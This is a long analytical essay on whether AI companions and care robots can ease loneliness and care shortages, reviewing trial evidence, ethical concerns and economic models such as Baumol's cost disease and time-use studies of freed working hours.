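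Comparing people before and after they get a companion isn't enough to show that the companion helped. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) relied on such comparisons because few studies had proper control groups. It found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations and depression by 0.46. But people often join a study when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. Visits from friendly researchers may also help.

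Trials with control groups give a weaker result. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) covers eight randomized trials with 611 people in total. Depression fell by 0.25 standard deviations more among people who used the agents than in the control groups. The average effect on loneliness looked large, at 0.67, but only three small trials measured it, and their results varied so much that the true effect could be anything from a very large reduction to a large increase.

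Even the result for depression is weaker evidence for the value of company than it seems. The largest of the eight trials, with 142 people, tested a computer program for cognitive training. Gou and colleagues found more consistent benefits from products that exercised people's minds than from those that offered companionship. epocrates' *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (2026) reports that in a 12-week trial of 112 people aged 65 and over with diabetes, those who had a smart speaker were less distressed, by about 1.5 points on a 20-point scale. But the speaker was meant to help them manage their diabetes, so they may have been less distressed because they felt healthier.

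In the trial closest to this question, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), Murayama and Takase recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo and gave half of them a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points among people with the robot and 0.6 among those without it. The 3.1-point difference is statistically significant but smaller than the 7-point difference that the researchers considered meaningful and had planned the trial around.

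However, trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies. When a participant told the robot about her day, an operator received the message and wrote a sympathetic answer for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could send messages too. The trial therefore shows that strangers can make lonely people feel somewhat better by speaking through a machine. A modern language model could probably write equally kind replies much faster, but we don't know whether they would help as much if people knew that no human had written them.

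A study in South Korea tested an AI care robot with 30 people who lived alone and compared them with a control group of 30 others who also lived alone. Over two months, isolation, loneliness and depression all improved more in the group with the robot, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. The same review describes a study of Hyodol, a companion robot for older people, in which some groups of users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

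Very little evidence goes beyond three months. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed only five older people who had a talking robot at home for a year and a half. Walter Boot, a psychologist at Weill Cornell Medicine who studies aging, told Fortune (2025) that people may feel good because they "played with a nice piece of technology", and asked what happens after three months. Researchers at Peking University have registered a trial that would give AI companions to older people in some Chinese villages and not others (*AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*). It was due to run for seven months, which is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

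Studies of younger people are larger but not encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, talking to a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But first-year students have hundreds of potential friends nearby, so the result may not apply to a woman of eighty-five who can't leave her flat and may have none.

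### Deception

The sociologist Sherry Turkle has written that robots may someday care *for* us but will never care *about* us, and Marshall agrees. If that is true, a woman who believes that her robot is fond of her is mistaken, and whoever gave it to her is taking advantage of the mistake. She may have stopped feeling lonely only because she thinks the robot is her friend.

One reply is that people can enjoy a machine's company without believing anything false about it. People enjoy novels and stuffed animals without being fooled by them, and the older people in Singapore seemed to like a chatbot more when it didn't seem human to them. Designers can take this into account. Berlinger (2026) studied documents written by and for the team behind ElliQ and found that the team had principles about preventing overdependence on the robot and about presenting it honestly.

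This reply works only for someone who can understand and remember what the machine is. A woman with severe dementia may take Paro for a living animal however often someone corrects her. Her carers already face the same problem without robots, for example when she asks where her dead husband is, and many would comfort her instead of correcting her again. If that is acceptable, letting her stroke Paro probably is too, as long as it is for her comfort and not to save anyone the trouble of sitting with her.

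### Dignity

The staff at Sakura who compared using Hug to handling luggage were objecting that a machine treats a person as an object. It has no respect for the person it lifts, while a good carer shows respect in many small ways, such as warning people before moving them and covering them with a towel.

But the view that the robot was disrespectful came from the staff, and Hundt criticizes Wright's book for telling readers too little about how the residents, nearly all of whom were disabled, saw things. One resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became so fond of Paro that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less. Some staff thought this attachment was good for her, while others found it distasteful and feared that she was retreating into a world of her own.

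Hundt suggests that Ito may have found the common room noisy and exhausting, and that the seal gave her comfort and an acceptable excuse to leave. If so, taking it away to make her socialize would have denied her a choice about her own life. Nobody knows whether this was true, but a carer can't tell whether a machine is undignified for someone without considering what that person wants. A man who feels humiliated when a young woman wipes him may find a toilet that washes him more dignified. Someone else may feel like a parcel in a mechanical hoist, and he should have a person lift him if one is available.

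There is also no dignity in waiting two hours in wet sheets because the only aide on duty is busy.

### An excuse to withdraw

Machines could also give other people a reason to visit less. A daughter whose father has a robot to talk to may come once a month instead of every Sunday. A government that has given old people free companion robots may cut their home aides' hours. Wright worries that cheap, barely adequate robots could push out better human care, and Hundt raises the possibility that old people would become lonelier as a result.

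Older people might also choose to withdraw from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about a year. People who kept using it for companionship had less contact with other people, and less contact predicted lower well-being. Most of the users weren't old, only 37% answered the second survey, and those who were already drifting away from their friends may have turned to the app for that reason. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that displacement of human contact is documented in some groups, but that nobody has measured its size across a whole population.

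Defenders of care robots can point to Japan, where nursing homes with more robots had more staff. Machines might also bring families closer. If a daughter no longer spends her visits cleaning her father's kitchen and sorting his pills, she can sit and talk with him, and she may come more often because the visits are more pleasant.

The Japanese results are only partly reassuring. Those homes were desperate for workers, so they had no reason to dismiss the ones they had, and many of their robots were sensors that call a person. A government short of money might use a talking companion as a reason to cut staff. The danger that human contact will be withdrawn is harder to address than the worry about deception, because better design can't remove it. It depends on what families and governments do once the machine is there, and on whether old people who want human contact can still get it.

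### Good care, poor care and no care

Today's machines can't lift an older person as safely or comfort them as well as a kind, skilled carer who has known them for years, and the machines may not notice when the person is quieter than usual. But many people don't have such a carer. About a quarter of older people worldwide are socially isolated, according to Satake and colleagues. In Singapore, estimates of social isolation among people aged 60 and over range from 17% to 47%, though only about 8% feel lonely, according to ifeng. Some people evidently like being alone, and they may not want a machine for company either.

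The value of a companion therefore depends on how much human contact somebody has and how much of it the machine drives away. Suppose M is the benefit he gets from the machine, H is the benefit of the human contact he has now, and s is the share of that contact he loses because of the machine. Then:

net benefit = M − s × H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grandfather gets company worth 10 points a week from his family, and a talking robot would add 4. If his family visits as much as before, he gains 4 points. If they cut their time with him by 40%, he gains nothing, and if they cut it by half, he is worse off by 1. A widow with no visitors has no human contact to lose, so she gains 4 points.

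Bodily care is similar. A bathing machine that is rougher than a good aide would be worse for someone who already has such an aide. A man with no help may have to go unwashed or climb into the bath alone and risk breaking a hip. For him, the machine has to be safer than climbing in alone, but it doesn't have to be as gentle as a good aide.

Most trials compare a machine with little or nothing. The lonely people in the Tokyo control group, for example, got no service during the four weeks. That comparison is right for someone who would otherwise be alone, but it can't show whether a robot is the best way to help her. When studies did compare alternatives, the plush toy did nearly as well as Paro, and the students got more from a stranger than from a chatbot. A city deciding how to help lonely old people would learn much more from a trial that gave some of them an AI companion and spent the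 same money on a weekly visitor for others.

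## The price of care when other things become cheap

A lonely man may gain more from a weekly visitor than from an AI companion, but the visitor will probably end up costing more. AI gets cheaper as computing does, while an hour's visit always takes an hour of somebody's time. The same is true of most care. If machines make nearly everything else cheap and people still have to provide care, the price of care will rise relative to other prices. It isn't obvious whether families will then end up with more care or less.

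### Baumol's cost disease

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen worked out the reason in the 1960s. Baumol's *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (1995) illustrates it with an imaginary economy that makes only cars and performances of Haydn quartets. Each car worker produces 4% more per hour every year and gets a 4% raise, so the labor cost of a car stays the same. Performing a quartet still takes four players as long as it did in Haydn's day. If the players get the same raise, a performance costs 4% more every year, and about twice as much after 18 years.

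The players' pay has to rise, or they could leave for better-paid jobs. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a series of blog posts on Baumol's 2012 book, describes the same pressure on garbage collectors' pay. Most economists seem to accept the idea. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reports that 59% of a panel of American economists agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing makes services such as education and health care more expensive.

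Baumol thinks productivity grows slowly in these services partly because each case is different, so the work can't be standardized, and partly because quality depends, or people think it does, on how much personal attention the customer gets. Both reasons apply to care. One old man's bad nights differ from another's, and a nursery that doubles the number of children per adult provides worse childcare, even if its output per worker looks higher.

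### An economy of 100 workers

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 80 make goods and 20 provide care. Each worker produces one unit a year. People always want four units of goods with each unit of care, and won't accept more of one in place of the other.

Machines then make each goods worker ten times as productive, while carers can do no more than before. Keeping four units of goods for every unit of care now takes only four goods workers for every ten carers, so about 71 people end up in care and 29 in goods. Together they produce 286 units of goods and 71 of care. That is about 3.6 times as much of each as before, so living standards rise about 3.6-fold even though goods workers are ten times as productive.

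If goods productivity rises g-fold and care productivity c-fold, then:

rise in living standards = 1 ÷ (0.8/g + 0.2/c)

However large g becomes, living standards can't rise more than fivefold unless c rises too. At the fivefold limit, machines make all the goods and all 100 workers are carers, who can provide only five times as much care as the original 20.

The ceiling depends on people never replacing care with goods, but a stairlift or a drug that prevents strokes can replace some care. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch between care and goods, and it is zero in the example so far. At an elasticity of one, people spend the same share of their income on care whatever it costs.

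| Goods productivity | Care productivity | Elasticity | Workers in care | Rise in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Unchanged | 0 | 71 | 3.6-fold |
| 10-fold | Unchanged | 0.5 | 44 | 4.9-fold |
| 10-fold | Unchanged | 1 | 20 | 6.3-fold |
| 10-fold | Doubled | 0 | 56 | 5.6-fold |
| 100-fold | Unchanged | 0 | 96 | 4.8-fold |
| 100-fold | Unchanged | 1 | 20 | 40-fold |

With an elasticity of one, people get the same amount of care as before but ten times as many goods, which makes them as well off as if they had 6.3 times as much of both. There is no longer a limit to how well off more goods can make them. If goods could replace care even more easily, people would move from care work to producing goods.

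When the productivity of care doubles, living standards rise 5.6-fold, which is more than they could rise if goods became entirely free but the productivity of care stayed the same. A bed sensor that let one night nurse look after twice as many people equally well could therefore be worth more than another huge fall in the price of furniture.

The cost disease also slows measured growth, because growth statistics weight each sector by its share of spending. Once 71% of spending goes to care, a further 10% rise in goods productivity adds only about 3% to output, compared with 8% at the start. In a blog post, Coey (2025) warns against inferring from slow growth that AI has changed little. Growth can approach zero because some things have become so abundant that people spend almost nothing on them, as happened with artificial light. Coey adds that an expensive service gives inventors a strong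 reason to find a substitute. Recordings, for example, have replaced most live music, including most quartets. Earlier trials of robots and chatbots leave open whether anything will replace carers as well as recordings replaced live music.

### Who can afford dearer care

Baumol's main message is the optimistic one that a society can have more of everything, including the services whose prices are rising, if productivity rises in some industries and falls in none. He compares the economy to a car that gets cheaper every year even though its steering wheel gets more expensive.

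He projected American price trends from 1990 to 2040. Health care would grow from 12% of GDP to more than 35%, and education from under 7% to nearly 30%, yet Americans could have over 3.5 times as much of every good and service as in 1990. This figure looks too high, because fifty years of growth at the 2% a year he assumes gives only about 2.7 times as much. But people would still be far richer, even while spending most of their income on health care and education.

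Some households might still be unable to afford the care they need. In the 100-worker economy everyone earns the same wage, so an hour of care costs an hour's pay both before and after the machines arrive. A worker's wage buys ten times as many goods as before, but no more hours of care. If a pensioner's income keeps up only with the price of goods, the money that once paid for ten hours of help now pays for one.

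Round-the-clock care is even harder to afford. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes more than four full-time workers. Nobody on an average wage can pay four other people the same wage, however cheap food and furniture become. Families can share the cost through insurance or taxes, because only some people need such care at any one time. But Baumol warns that governments under financial pressure tend to let services shrink or get worse.

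*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI might strain public budgets in the European Union. In the main scenario, AI raises output by 12%, and governments expand health care, education and other public services as much as citizens want now that they are richer. At today's tax rates, budget deficits then grow by nearly 1% of output. The cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of that increase. Nearly all of it comes from income shifting from wages to capital, which European countries tax more lightly.

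On these estimates, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to deficits, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%, so either somebody pays more tax or some people don't get the care they want. The scenario assumes that machines take over only an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, so it is weak evidence about an economy with AGI.

Baumol's argument also assumes that wages rise with productivity, which The Incidental Economist lists among the argument's hidden assumptions. AI could break that link. If machines took over most other jobs, many people might compete for care work and hold down carers' pay. Care would then be cheap for anyone who owned shares in the machines, but no more affordable for a nursery worker who needed a nursery place for her own son, because her pay would have fallen along with the fee.

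### Work that growth needs and work that it doesn't

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, analyzes an economy in which AGI is so advanced that wages no longer keep up with output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all valuable work, including physical work, if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. (He has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

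His model divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. To keep growing, the economy must do more and more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, or else the value of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that this kind includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

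Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + human work measured in computing power)

In a model where a person's work counts as the computing power a machine would need to do the same thing, workers' share of income shrinks toward zero because computing power grows and the number of people doesn't. Their total pay doesn't fall below its level before AGI, because they could always work among themselves as they used to. Individual workers may still earn less than before, and even total pay can fall below that level if people and machines compete for something else that is scarce, such as land.

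In Restrepo's model, the cost disease can raise carers' pay only so far. If a machine could do an hour of a carer's work with $30 of computing power, nobody would pay a human carer more than $30 an hour for the same service. If the machine needed ten times as much computing power to make up for its lack of a human touch, the limit would be $300. Baumol's quartet players face no such limit, because nothing else counts as a live performance.

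The limit exists only if enough computing power can make up for the human touch. Restrepo defends this assumption by asking whether you would deny a sick child the best medical AI because it wasn't human. Hardly anyone would, but the example is about diagnosis and treatment. A girl in the hospital can have an AI doctor and still want her father to hold her hand, and it's hard to see how more computing power could replace him.

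Restrepo doesn't put childcare or the care of old people in either group. His definition of supplementary work depends on what a growing economy needs *more* of, so care could qualify even though babies would die without it. A country could build ten times as many data centers and power stations without any child getting an extra minute of attention. If the price of care also stayed within limits, it would count as supplementary work.

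Care could still be a welfare bottleneck, because prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. A two-year-old buys nothing, and an old man with a small pension adds little to demand, however badly he needs help. Most families also provide care without pay, so a shortage of it may never show up in output at all. In the strictest case, where welfare is the smaller of goods and attention, these people gain nothing from growth unless they also get more attention. (If output measured their welfare perfectly, care would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition too, since its value would rise without limit.)

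Care is also physical, so people may keep doing it for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's model so that machines need far more computing power for physical work than for mental work. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income forever. In Bara's numerical example, machines can do physical work but need ten million times as much computing power for it as for mental work. They take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The figures are rough guesses, and the example assumes that robots never learn to do a task with less computing power, so 92 years is probably much too long.

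### The relational sector

Others expect people to keep working because customers will want some things provided by a human. A human-intrinsic good is one that people value partly because a human provides it, such as a concert by live musicians. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that sells these goods the relational sector, and he expects it to grow as machines make everything else cheap. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the idea that AI will leave people with good jobs.

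Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the money they saved on other things. One study he relies on attributes more than 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education, which involve dealing with other people.

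He argues that the human element is part of what these customers are buying. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. If people want more of such services as they get richer, their spending will keep others employed. Imas calls the cost disease "a feature, not a bug" because the rising price of human services goes towards human wages. He accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, but doesn't expect it to approach zero. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. His view fits with OpenAI's proposal to expand jobs in care.

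A rich family can use only so much care, whereas it can keep buying more of most of these other services. A billionaire can buy a hundred handmade suits but has little use for a hundred nannies for one child. Demand for care therefore depends on how widely a society spreads its income. If most of the gains from AI went to a few thousand families, each would employ a few more carers, and millions of people who needed help couldn't afford it.

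### What art prints can show about nursing

Imas supports the idea of a human premium with two experiments. In one, with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. In the other, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value if it was the only copy rather than one of many, while a print made with AI gained only 21%. (In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas recalled that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints.)

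Neither result applies easily to nursing or childcare. The owner of a unique print may enjoy it more because nobody else has one, but a child gains nothing when other children cannot get a nursery place. Some parents might pay extra for a nursery that turns most families away, but they would be paying for status or a better chance at a good school, and no child would get more attention.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) also reports that even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people bid for a work of art. Patients probably don't think like this. A man who likes his nurse is unlikely to mind that an AI writes up her notes, particularly if it gives her more time to sit with him.

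Imas gives a different and better reason for extending his argument to nurses and childcare workers, whose attention, memory and warmth he says are part of the service. This has some support from evidence that human touch comforts people more than a robot's, and that texting a stranger relieves loneliness more than texting a chatbot. But the evidence doesn't show how much anyone would pay for the difference.

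A recent survey is somewhat closer to care than the art prints are. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent could do. People were less willing to hand over tasks involving mental or physical health than tasks involving travel or communication, and less willing when they thought automation would take away personal fulfillment. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say. However, the survey was about software, so none of the tasks involved washing or lifting anybody. People may also have been reluctant because they feared mistakes, in which case the human premium in health care would shrink as AI became more reliable.

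The Japanese experiment with hypothetical wages is more directly relevant. Women whose hypothetical wages rose tended to hire a person to care for an older relative, as Imas would predict. But overall, people chose robots more often than hired help, so many of them would apparently prefer a robot in the house to a stranger.

Imas acknowledged in the interview that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human doing each part of it. For care, researchers would need to ask the person receiving it as well as the relative who pays, since the two may disagree.

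Even a large premium for human care might not help carers much. *Human-Provenance Verification* points out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do most care work, and warns that somebody else could collect the extra money. For example, an agency could charge families more for a guaranteed human aide and pay her the same as before. Also, a small child or a dying man often wants a particular person, whom no agency can supply at any price.

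### Trammell's case against a human premium

Imas's essay was partly an answer to Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch and a research scholar at Stanford. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, March 2026), Trammell argues that people's taste for human-intrinsic goods will slow the fall in workers' share of income but probably won't stop it.

He begins with the best case for the other side. Suppose a person's welfare depends on machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

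u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of welfare and human services only up to 1, so this person could live very well without any human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less welfare than the one before, and the supply of human services per person can't grow much, because there is at most one worker per person. Prices depend on how much welfare one more unit of each would add. If L stays at 1, human services always provide about 0.6 units of welfare, and spending changes as follows.

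| Machine-made goods (K) | Welfare from them | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 9% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 12% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 99% |

Once people have nearly all the welfare that machine-made goods can give them, they will pay hardly anything for more of those goods and will spend almost all their money on human services. Even a weak preference for human services can therefore keep workers' share of income high. Spending is also a poor measure of welfare. In the last row of the table, people spend 99% of their money on services that provide 6% of their welfare.

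For someone who depends on care, it would make more sense to swap the two numbers, so that goods can provide at most 1 unit of welfare and human attention at most 10. With attention (L) at 1, unlimited goods would bring that person's welfare to 7.3 out of a possible 11. Doubling the attention would add another 2.3, more than twice the most that goods could provide.

Trammell doubts that people will end up spending almost everything on human services. Other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and clear flight paths for private jets. In fields such as war, lawsuits and advertising, people want more than their rivals have, so no amount is enough. Some people will want to buy more years of life. If spending on any of these grows fast enough, the share going to human services will shrink.

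He also expects inventors to keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and then spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost nothing on singers because they would rather have cars and phones. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as companies invented other drinks.

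In the interview with Patel, Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. He counts any job as relational if customers will pay more to have a person do even one part of it, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis. Trammell himself names nursing and teaching as exceptions to the historical pattern, since nobody has found a way to do them with much less labor. He thinks this is because no machine has human abilities, and that once such machines exist, being human will be a weak advantage.

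He is probably right about singers and sodas. Care is a harder test, because it is harder for a new kind of carer to satisfy a frightened child at night than for a new drink to taste nice. But the disagreement matters less for families than it may seem, because the two economists are arguing about shares of income, not amounts of care. Workers now receive about 60% of income. If that fell to 5% in an economy a hundred times as large, their total income would still be more than eight times what it is today. Similarly, the share of spending that goes to care could collapse while everyone got plenty of care, provided that the people who needed it could pay.

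### The time that care takes

Trammell's most original argument is that human-intrinsic goods cost the buyer time as well as money. In Becker's model, too, time is part of the price of everything. A concert takes an evening, and as other ways to spend an evening improve, fewer people will want to go, even if the ticket is free. Trammell expects most people to prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver for the same reason, since they can only be in one car at a time. He changes his formula so that L is the share of a person's time spent on human services:

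u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

N is the quality of what machines provide. Suppose the person already has so many machine-made goods that the bracket is close to 1. If N is 0.5, an hour with a human performer is worth twice as much as an hour with a machine. If inventors raise N to 2, the hour with a human is worth half as much as the hour with a machine, and the person stops seeing human performers.

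This seems right for concerts, and it may be right for some kinds of company. An old man might prefer an extraordinary film to a dull visitor. But it doesn't apply to somebody who needs care all day. When an aide helps him out of bed and stays within earshot, she doesn't use up time that he could have spent on something better. Without her he can't get to the film at all. If he can enjoy himself only during the share of the day (c) when somebody is there to help, his welfare is closer to:

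u = c × N(1 − e^−K)

Now a rise in N from 0.5 to 2 makes each hour of care worth four times as much to him, so better machines increase the value of care instead of crowding it out. A machine that could give the same help would still compete with the aide, but it would have to win by giving good care, not by being more entertaining.

Paid childcare also differs from a concert in that it frees the buyer's time instead of using it. The more parents could do with a free afternoon, the more they will pay for somebody to look after their child. The child has plenty of time and has to spend it with someone.

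The argument applies most strongly to people who provide care themselves. Trammell cites Yanagimoto (2026), who suggests that people have fewer children than they used to partly because raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever while the alternatives keep getting better. This could also explain why government payments to parents have so little effect on birth rates, since money doesn't give parents back their free time. A daughter deciding whether to spend Sunday with her father faces the same choice, and better machines will give her increasingly appealing things to do instead.

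## Whether people freed from other work would give more care

If AI gave a daughter every Friday off, she could spend the day with her father, or she could sleep late and watch television. AI could relieve the shortage indirectly by doing other work, if people used the time or money they gained for care. That depends on what millions of people like her would choose, whether anyone would pay for more carers, and whether people who had lost other jobs would want the work.

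### The hours that less paid work would free

Americans aged 15 and over average 3.0 hours of paid work a day, counting weekends and people without jobs. If AI halved that, the average person would gain:

3.0 × 365 ÷ 2 ≈ 550 hours a year

The same people now spend about 234 hours a year on active care for children and adults. They could double that by spending 43% of the freed time on it.

Paid work is unlikely to halve soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, but only about one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even if paid work did halve, the time available for care would depend on how the free hours were distributed. If everyone worked half days, a two-year-old's parents could take turns being at home. If half of all workers lost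 their jobs and the rest kept their hours, some parents would have all day free but no wage, and others would have no more time than now.

### Where lost working hours went in the Great Recession

Between 2008 and 2010, private-sector working hours in the United States fell by about 7%. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013), in *Time Use during the Great Recession*, used time diaries to find out what people did instead. They compared states to see which other activities grew more where paid work fell more. Simply comparing diaries from before and during the recession would have misled them, because leisure was already rising and housework already falling.

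Home production took up roughly 30% of the lost hours and leisure roughly 50%, most of it sleep and television. The economists' earlier working paper, *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), gives a more detailed breakdown, which we can apply to the 550 hours.

| Use of the lost working time | Share | Hours a year, out of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, including sleep | About 50% | 275 |
| Housework, shopping and home repairs | About 28% | 154 |
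| Education, own health and civic activities | About 12% | 66 |
| Childcare | 5–6% | 28–33 |
| Care of other adults | About 4% | 22 |
| Looking for work | About 1% | 6 |

At these shares, halving paid work would add about 30 hours of childcare a year per person, or five minutes a day. Active care, including care of other adults, would rise by a little over a fifth. Across about 270 million people, the increase would come to some 14 billion hours a year, more than half of it for children. That total is close to the 15 billion hours that the diaries record for all unpaid eldercare.

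The childcare share is uncertain. It was 7–8% in the two later periods that Aguiar and colleagues examined, but in the earliest one childcare fell slightly where paid work fell. Some of the extra childcare may also have replaced a nursery or babysitter the family could no longer afford, without increasing the total care the child received. But people who had lost their income and hoped to be back at work soon may not have been ready to take on new responsibilities. People with secure incomes might give more of their time.

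Time counted as leisure can also include care, such as an evening spent watching television with a frail father. And childcare grew proportionally more than leisure. A 10% fall in paid work was associated with a rise of about 3.7% in childcare and 1.5% in leisure.

Kalil and Ziol-Guest, in *The Great Recession and Married Parents' Use of Time*, found that married fathers became more likely to do some childcare during the Great Recession, but those who did spent the same amount of time on it as before.

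### Shorter working weeks

A law that permanently shortens the working week is a closer match to what AI might do than a recession, which takes away work that people wanted. Japan cut its standard week in stages from 48 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea began moving from 44 hours to 40 in 2004. In *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011) compared time diaries from before and after these cuts. After adjusting for changes in age and education, they found that paid work and study fell by about 18 minutes a day in each country.

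People spent almost none of that time on household production, which in this study includes childcare. The Japanese took most of it as leisure and spent 8 of their roughly 12 extra minutes of leisure watching television. Koreans spent more time than before on personal care, particularly washing and grooming, and less on household production.

These are averages for everyone, including people whose hours the law didn't affect. They also don't adjust for the number of children in each home, so falling birth rates could have hidden an increase in care per child. *A gift of time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2013), a follow-up on the workers most likely to have been affected, again found that the Japanese used the time for leisure, but Koreans put part of it into household production.

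France's 35-hour week reform cut hours without cutting wages, as OpenAI's proposal for a shorter week would. The reform stopped partway when a new government took office in 2002, leaving some full-time employees on 35 hours and others on 39 or more. *How Do Men and Women Use Extra Time?*, by Pailhé, Solaz and Souletie, compares diaries from 2009–10 for workers in the two groups, matched for similar jobs, pay and families.

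Men on the shorter week did 42 minutes less paid work a day and 12 minutes more housework, mainly jobs that can wait, such as repairs and gardening. Women did 34 minutes less paid work and 5 minutes more of the childcare that can't wait, such as feeding, washing and help with homework. By comparison, French women's childcare had risen by only 13 minutes a day in the previous 25 years. The extra childcare took up about 15% of the time women gained from the shorter week. At that rate, 550 free hours a year would yield about 80 more hours of childcare.

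The women on 35 hours also spent 41 minutes less each weekday doing two things at once. A mother who no longer has to cook while checking homework may give better care in the same number of minutes, which a count of hours wouldn't show. But workers who cared more about family life may have chosen employers with shorter hours, and matching on age or pay can't fully correct the comparison for that.

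### Retirement and parents without jobs

Retirement frees more time than any of these reforms. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 diaries, people aged 65 to 74 spent 2.7 fewer hours a day on paid work and commuting than people aged 55 to 64. The older group had 1.7 more hours of leisure and did about half an hour more housework, but they spent about as long caring for other people (0.38 hours a day, compared with 0.40).

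The two age groups are different people, and the older group has fewer children at home and more health problems. Some of them may also be looking after a husband or wife during time they report as cooking or watching television. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that free time alone leads people to provide active care for others.

Need seems to matter more. Among adults with a child under 6, those without jobs spend 3.3 hours a day caring for children in their home, compared with 1.7 hours for those with jobs. The difference of 1.6 hours is more than a quarter of the 5.7 hours a day that a 40-hour job takes when averaged over the week. That probably overstates how much care a parent would add after losing a job to AI, because many of the parents without jobs gave up work to look after the child. But it suggests that freed hours would add the most care in families where someone already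 needs it.

A widow with no relatives nearby would gain little from this, however much free time other families had. She would need a volunteer or a paid carer.

### The case for moving workers into paid care

In August 2026, Alex Martin Richmond and Ronnie Chatterji proposed using the gains from AGI to employ many more nurses, teachers, childcare workers and home aides. Richmond is a labor economist at OpenAI and Chatterji is its chief economist, according to the program for OpenAI's online event *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*. OpenAI stands to benefit if people believe that those who lose jobs to AI will find good ones elsewhere.

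Richmond and Chatterji expect AGI to raise incomes and make many goods cheaper, leaving families and governments with more to spend on care they now go without. Much of the new demand would be for better care. Parents may want smaller classes, for example, but they don't want their children to spend twice as many years at school. AI would also take over lesson plans and medical records, giving teachers and nurses more time with students and patients.

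They also expect that doing work faster will create more work. At Stanford Children's Hospital, new methods cut some heart scans from about 90 minutes to 10. Each scan takes less labor, but the hospital can scan more children, and staff then have more results to explain to families.

Even modest improvements would require many more people. Cutting average class sizes in American schools by a fifth would require about 920,000 more teachers. Giving the lowest-achieving quarter of pupils 90 hours of tutoring a year, in groups of three, would require about 400,000 tutors. Even without any such plan, the number of home health and personal care aides is officially projected to grow by about 740,000 between 2024 and 2034, to 5.1 million, mainly because the population is aging.

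Halving paid work would free nearly 150 billion hours a year, far more than the roughly 12.5 billion that 920,000 teachers and another 5.1 million aides would work full-time. There are obstacles other than time, and Richmond and Chatterji concede most of them.

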